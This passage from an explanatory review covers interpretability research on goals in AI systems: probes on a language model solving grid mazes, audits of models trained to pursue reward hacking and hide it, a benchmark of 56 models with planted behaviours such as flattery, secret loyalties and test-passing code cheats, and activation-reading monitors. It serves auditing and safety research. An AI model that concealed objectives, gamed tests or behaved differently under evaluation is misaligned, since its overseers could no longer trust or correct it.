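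If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.2. So longer goals can make up for poor performance.

The proof is rather like offering someone a series of bets. The agent has to try an action 100 times, returning to the same state each time. To succeed, it can aim for a particular result either at most r times or more than r times, and its choices reveal which one it pursues. When r is low, a good agent pursues "more than r". As r increases, it eventually switches to "at most r". If it switches at around 70, the probability of the result is about 0.7.

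Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and the average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. A second theorem shows that there is no such guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

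Sokoban appears to fall outside the theorem. A box in a corner can never leave it, so the player can't reach every state from every other. The network also has one built-in task rather than a choice of many goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything, but limited observation isn't the obstacle in Sokoban. Researchers know the Sokoban network has a model of consequences because they found the kernels.

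Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a model exists in the agent's policy, and Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't prove the agent uses the model to plan. Their procedure treats the agent as a black box and is the same for every agent, which avoids the worry that a flexible alignment map has been fitted to one network. But it would work equally well on an enormous table listing a good action for every history and goal. The table would contain all the information in a world model, yet looking up an entry involves no prediction, comparison of options or search.

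Ruling out the table would require limiting the agent's size, and Hubinger and colleagues' argument for search depends partly on such a limit. Instructions for one long maze take up a lot of space and a list covering every maze takes up far more, but a general method for finding routes is short. Training that favours compact networks should therefore favour search when situations vary enough. This makes search more likely in a capable network but doesn't prove that any particular network searches.

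## Language models: evidence for goals in activations

Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect every channel of the Sokoban network because it had only 96. Language models have billions of weights, so researchers looking for goals in them mostly study activations. Some train classifiers to read a model's plans from its activations. Others plant an objective in a model and test whether auditors can find it, or train a second model to describe activations in English.

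### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, a task similar to the maze network's. The prompt contains a text grid, with symbols for the walls, the goal and the model's position, and an instruction to find the shortest route. The model writes out some reasoning, chooses one of four directions, and then receives the updated grid. The researchers kept the whole grid visible because even a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends when some squares were hidden. From such failures, they could not have told whether a model lacked the goal or the ability to reach it.

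They generated 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares wide and ranging from open spaces to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each. The model chose a move on a shortest route 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids and was right 66.6% of the time in mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then mirrored each grid, rotated it, transposed it, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, and they conclude that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But the test could miss a habit such as moving right. In random grids, the habit would help about as often as it hurt. Mirroring would only swap the grids where it helped with those where it hurt, so the average difference would still be close to zero.

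Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves in these grids were wrong, and 75% of the wrong moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

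Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also be responsible, since it explains how to pick up keys and stresses that the model needs one to open a door. The behaviour fits either a second, weaker goal or a single goal plus a distraction, as with the maze network's cheese and corner.

### Reading a map and a plan

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to find out what it represents. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning, and again just before it gave its answer. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, a probe had to classify what was in that square.

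A probe with a hidden layer of neurons classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% in 11-by-11 grids. It identified 83% to 99% of the goals, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest grids. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% when it used activations from after the reasoning.

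A linear probe reached only 39.1%, from which Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But a linear probe would probably fail at this task anyway. It calculates the score for "goal" as a weighted sum, so the score steadily rises or falls as the queried square moves to the right. Picking out the goal requires a score that peaks at one square, which a weighted sum can't produce even if the activations contain the goal's exact coordinates. When the researchers trained probes to estimate the distance to the goal, which doesn't involve querying squares, the linear probe did nearly as well as the non-linear one. Before the reasoning, their average errors were 3.4 and 3.2 steps.

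The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder produced all ten at once, so that it couldn't use earlier predictions to guess later ones. With activations from before the reasoning, the best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time. With activations from after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the broad layout and towards the next move.

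Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and five moves 0.1% of the time. Beating these rates shows little, because routes often contain straight stretches, and a decoder with only the rough direction of the goal would do it. The decoder might also be computing the route itself. In that case larger decoders should do better, but one with four layers did not consistently outperform one with two. This is only weak evidence against that possibility, since a large decoder trained on 3,000 examples may do badly just because it overfits.

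Probes can also miss information. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually chosen a move, so its activations or the text it has written must contain that choice. The decoder still got a third of the moves wrong.

### Whether the model uses the map

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to compile an extensive catalogue of the information in activations. It adds that one must still consider carefully what the presence of that information implies. Different prompts almost always produce different activations, so a powerful enough probe could read anything the prompt determines, even whether the grid has a prime number of walls.

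Arghal and colleagues tried to connect the decoded maps to behaviour. If the model's picture of the grid is inaccurate, a move that is wrong on the true grid may be right on that picture. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

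This is a sensible way to separate what a model tries to do from what it can do, but the rest of the data is less favourable. If the model acts on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the true grid does. Averaged over grid sizes, however, 82.5% of moves were right on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the true grid, depending on its size. Many of the map's errors may therefore come from the probe. Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall to forcing the probe to name one position each for the agent and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions raised the map's score above the true grid's, but it also lets more moves count as right.

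They also ran interchange interventions on 7-by-7 grids. They made pairs of grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was, so that no move was right in both, and copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Replacing the activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had read the map. Replacing them at every layer did change the move, but only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is much like showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores its goal.

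The experiments show that one can decode the map, but not whether the model uses it. The transplants may have failed because the model can still read the original grid in the prompt, or because other layers hold further copies of the map, as other parts of the maze network did with the cheese's position.

Even if the model relied on a map, the map would only give the position of the square marked as the goal. A model told to avoid that square would need the same information. To find something more like a goal, researchers could keep the grid fixed and change the instruction, for example from reaching the goal square to reaching the key. They could then look for activations that differ between the two instructions and test whether transplanting them redirects the model on new grids.

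### A planted objective

In the grid, the prompt states the goal, so the researchers know what to look for, but an auditor of a deployed model may not. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues created a test for this situation by training a language model to pursue and conceal the goal of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways that the designers of the scoring didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its goal detected it.

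Marks and colleagues introduced a way around the concealment, which is to have the model write the user's next message. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation, and when writing as the user it may reveal things that it has learned to hide when replying as the assistant. They also had the model continue plain text without a conversation format. Neither technique requires access to activations or weights.

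The teams had to identify the model's objective, and the researchers could mark their answers right or wrong because they knew what they had trained the model to do. A correct answer attributes a goal to the model, but it needn't specify which weights represent that goal or how they affect the model's replies. An auditor can reach a correct answer from a revealing feature or training document, even though both are only associated with the objective.

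The known answer is limited too, because it covers only what the researchers trained for and how the model then behaves. It doesn't show whether the model represents an outcome and chooses actions to bring it about, or has only learned a set of habits.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of audit. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Half the copies learned a behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about a fictional model, whose role the copy then had to play. They also trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models.

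The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
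| Choosing how a reply begins, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools work without access to the model's internals. Five tools that used the internals raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. For models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because it made the models produce false confessions of misbehaviour, which misled the investigator.

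One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which picks out features as a crosscoder does, but from a single layer. In the model that opposed AI regulation, it showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with this hint and in 1 of 16 without it. With two of the tools that use only prompts, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs.

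Another model cheats on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This feature was relevant, but a feature can indicate a subject without indicating what the model does about it, and the investigator asked general questions about code and missed the cheating.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents, with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time with models trained on conversations, with the stronger concealment training. One possible explanation is multiple realisation. A model trained on documents may act on a stored description of its behaviour, while one trained on conversations may only have a habit of behaving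 that way. The scores can't confirm this, because the models also differ in how readily they confess, but they show that success with one kind of model may not carry over to another, just as Kim's evidence about jadeite did not carry over to nephrite.

Sheshadri and colleagues know which weights are responsible for each behaviour because they planted it with an adapter, an addition to the original model's weights that adds at most 64 rank-one pieces to each matrix it alters. Removing the adapters would restore the original Llama. A mechanistic statement would have to go further and explain how those pieces detect a suitable situation and alter the reply.

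These numbers may also understate what auditors can do now. Haiku 4.5 was a small model and often didn't use its tools at all. In two thirds of the runs where it could have a model continue plain text but had to write the prompts itself, it never tried to. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. They also warn that behaviours planted by such narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually.

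### Translating activations into English

Features come with short labels that an auditor still has to interpret. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the labels with whole descriptions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h, inserted where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

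1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers encouraged readability by first training the verbaliser on ordinary summaries and then penalising it for drifting too far from that style. The descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the text never mentions. The researchers therefore rely more on themes that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

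The descriptions have helped to explain real behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. This hypothesis led the researchers to faulty training data, which confirmed it. Someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

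Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to AI agents investigating the reward-hacking model from the 2025 audit. These agents found the cause more often than agents without the method, and they did not need the model's training data, which earlier work had required. According to the technology site Noqta, they succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the alternatives. At that rate, an auditor who used the method once would probably still miss the objective.

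*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these autoencoders could recover the objectives of further training by describing how a model's activations had changed. The results on four models were largely positive. An autoencoder trained on the original model also worked on lightly retrained versions, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model. An auditor may not need a new autoencoder for every version.

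### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations. The description may still be wrong about what the activations do. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "king" when the text was about a queen. The reconstructor could learn to translate "king" into the activations for a queen, and the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was false.

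This happens in practice, at least on a small scale. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained pairs of verbalisers and reconstructors in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. The pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Two obvious changes to the training did not solve the problem.

A stronger check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In a toy experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a description said even numbers would earn a reward. They rewrote it to say even numbers would be penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, which changed the model's answers. In an experiment on rhyme, they changed the planned ending of a line from "rabbit" to "mouse", and this kind of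 edit worked about half the time.

Unlike the probes in the grid, these edits show that the activations affect what the model does, but they don't show that the description uses the right concept. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit about even numbers might have changed a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or simply a tendency towards certain outputs. The edit would have the same effect in all three cases. If it changed a belief, the model might still pursue the reward as much as before, just as the maze network apparently still sought the cheese but located it in the wrong place.

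The same ambiguity affects the method's most prominent use, detecting when a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. Descriptions that mention testing appear more often in evaluations than in real conversations, and less often when researchers make the evaluations more realistic. So something in the activations tracks the difference. Šekrst and Geld reply that this could be a representation of the prompt looking artificial, without any belief about being tested.

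*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses tests whose answers don't depend on reconstruction. In one, the autoencoder describes activations from a model reading an English essay, and the descriptions are checked for whether they reveal the writer's native language, which the essay collection records. Similar tests for goals are hard to build because researchers can check only against goals they stated in a prompt or planted themselves.

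### Monitoring without a full account

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results.

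Anthropic made the change partly because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Investigators of recent incidents also need to know why a model acted as it did, and they can't wait for a full account of its weights.

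A monitor based on natural language autoencoders could be useful without such an account. If descriptions that mention deceiving the user tend to appear before deceptive actions, the monitor can raise an alarm even if "deceiving" is not quite the right word for what the activations represent. Its developers can measure how often it misses bad actions or raises false alarms, at least for the kinds of action they know about.

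A description concerns one set of activations on one input, but a claim about a goal also predicts what the model will do in situations nobody has observed yet. If descriptions mention the same aim across many inputs, this is evidence that the aim is a lasting feature of the model. Successful edits are evidence that the aim influences the model's actions. Neither kind of evidence identifies the weights that maintain the aim across inputs.

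The translation also leaves unstated the bridge principle, the rule that turns activations into a phrase such as "wants to please the user". That rule is itself a language model, and its weights are as hard to interpret as those of the model it describes. The equations for a vector-set circuit, by contrast, are conditions on weights that anyone can check.
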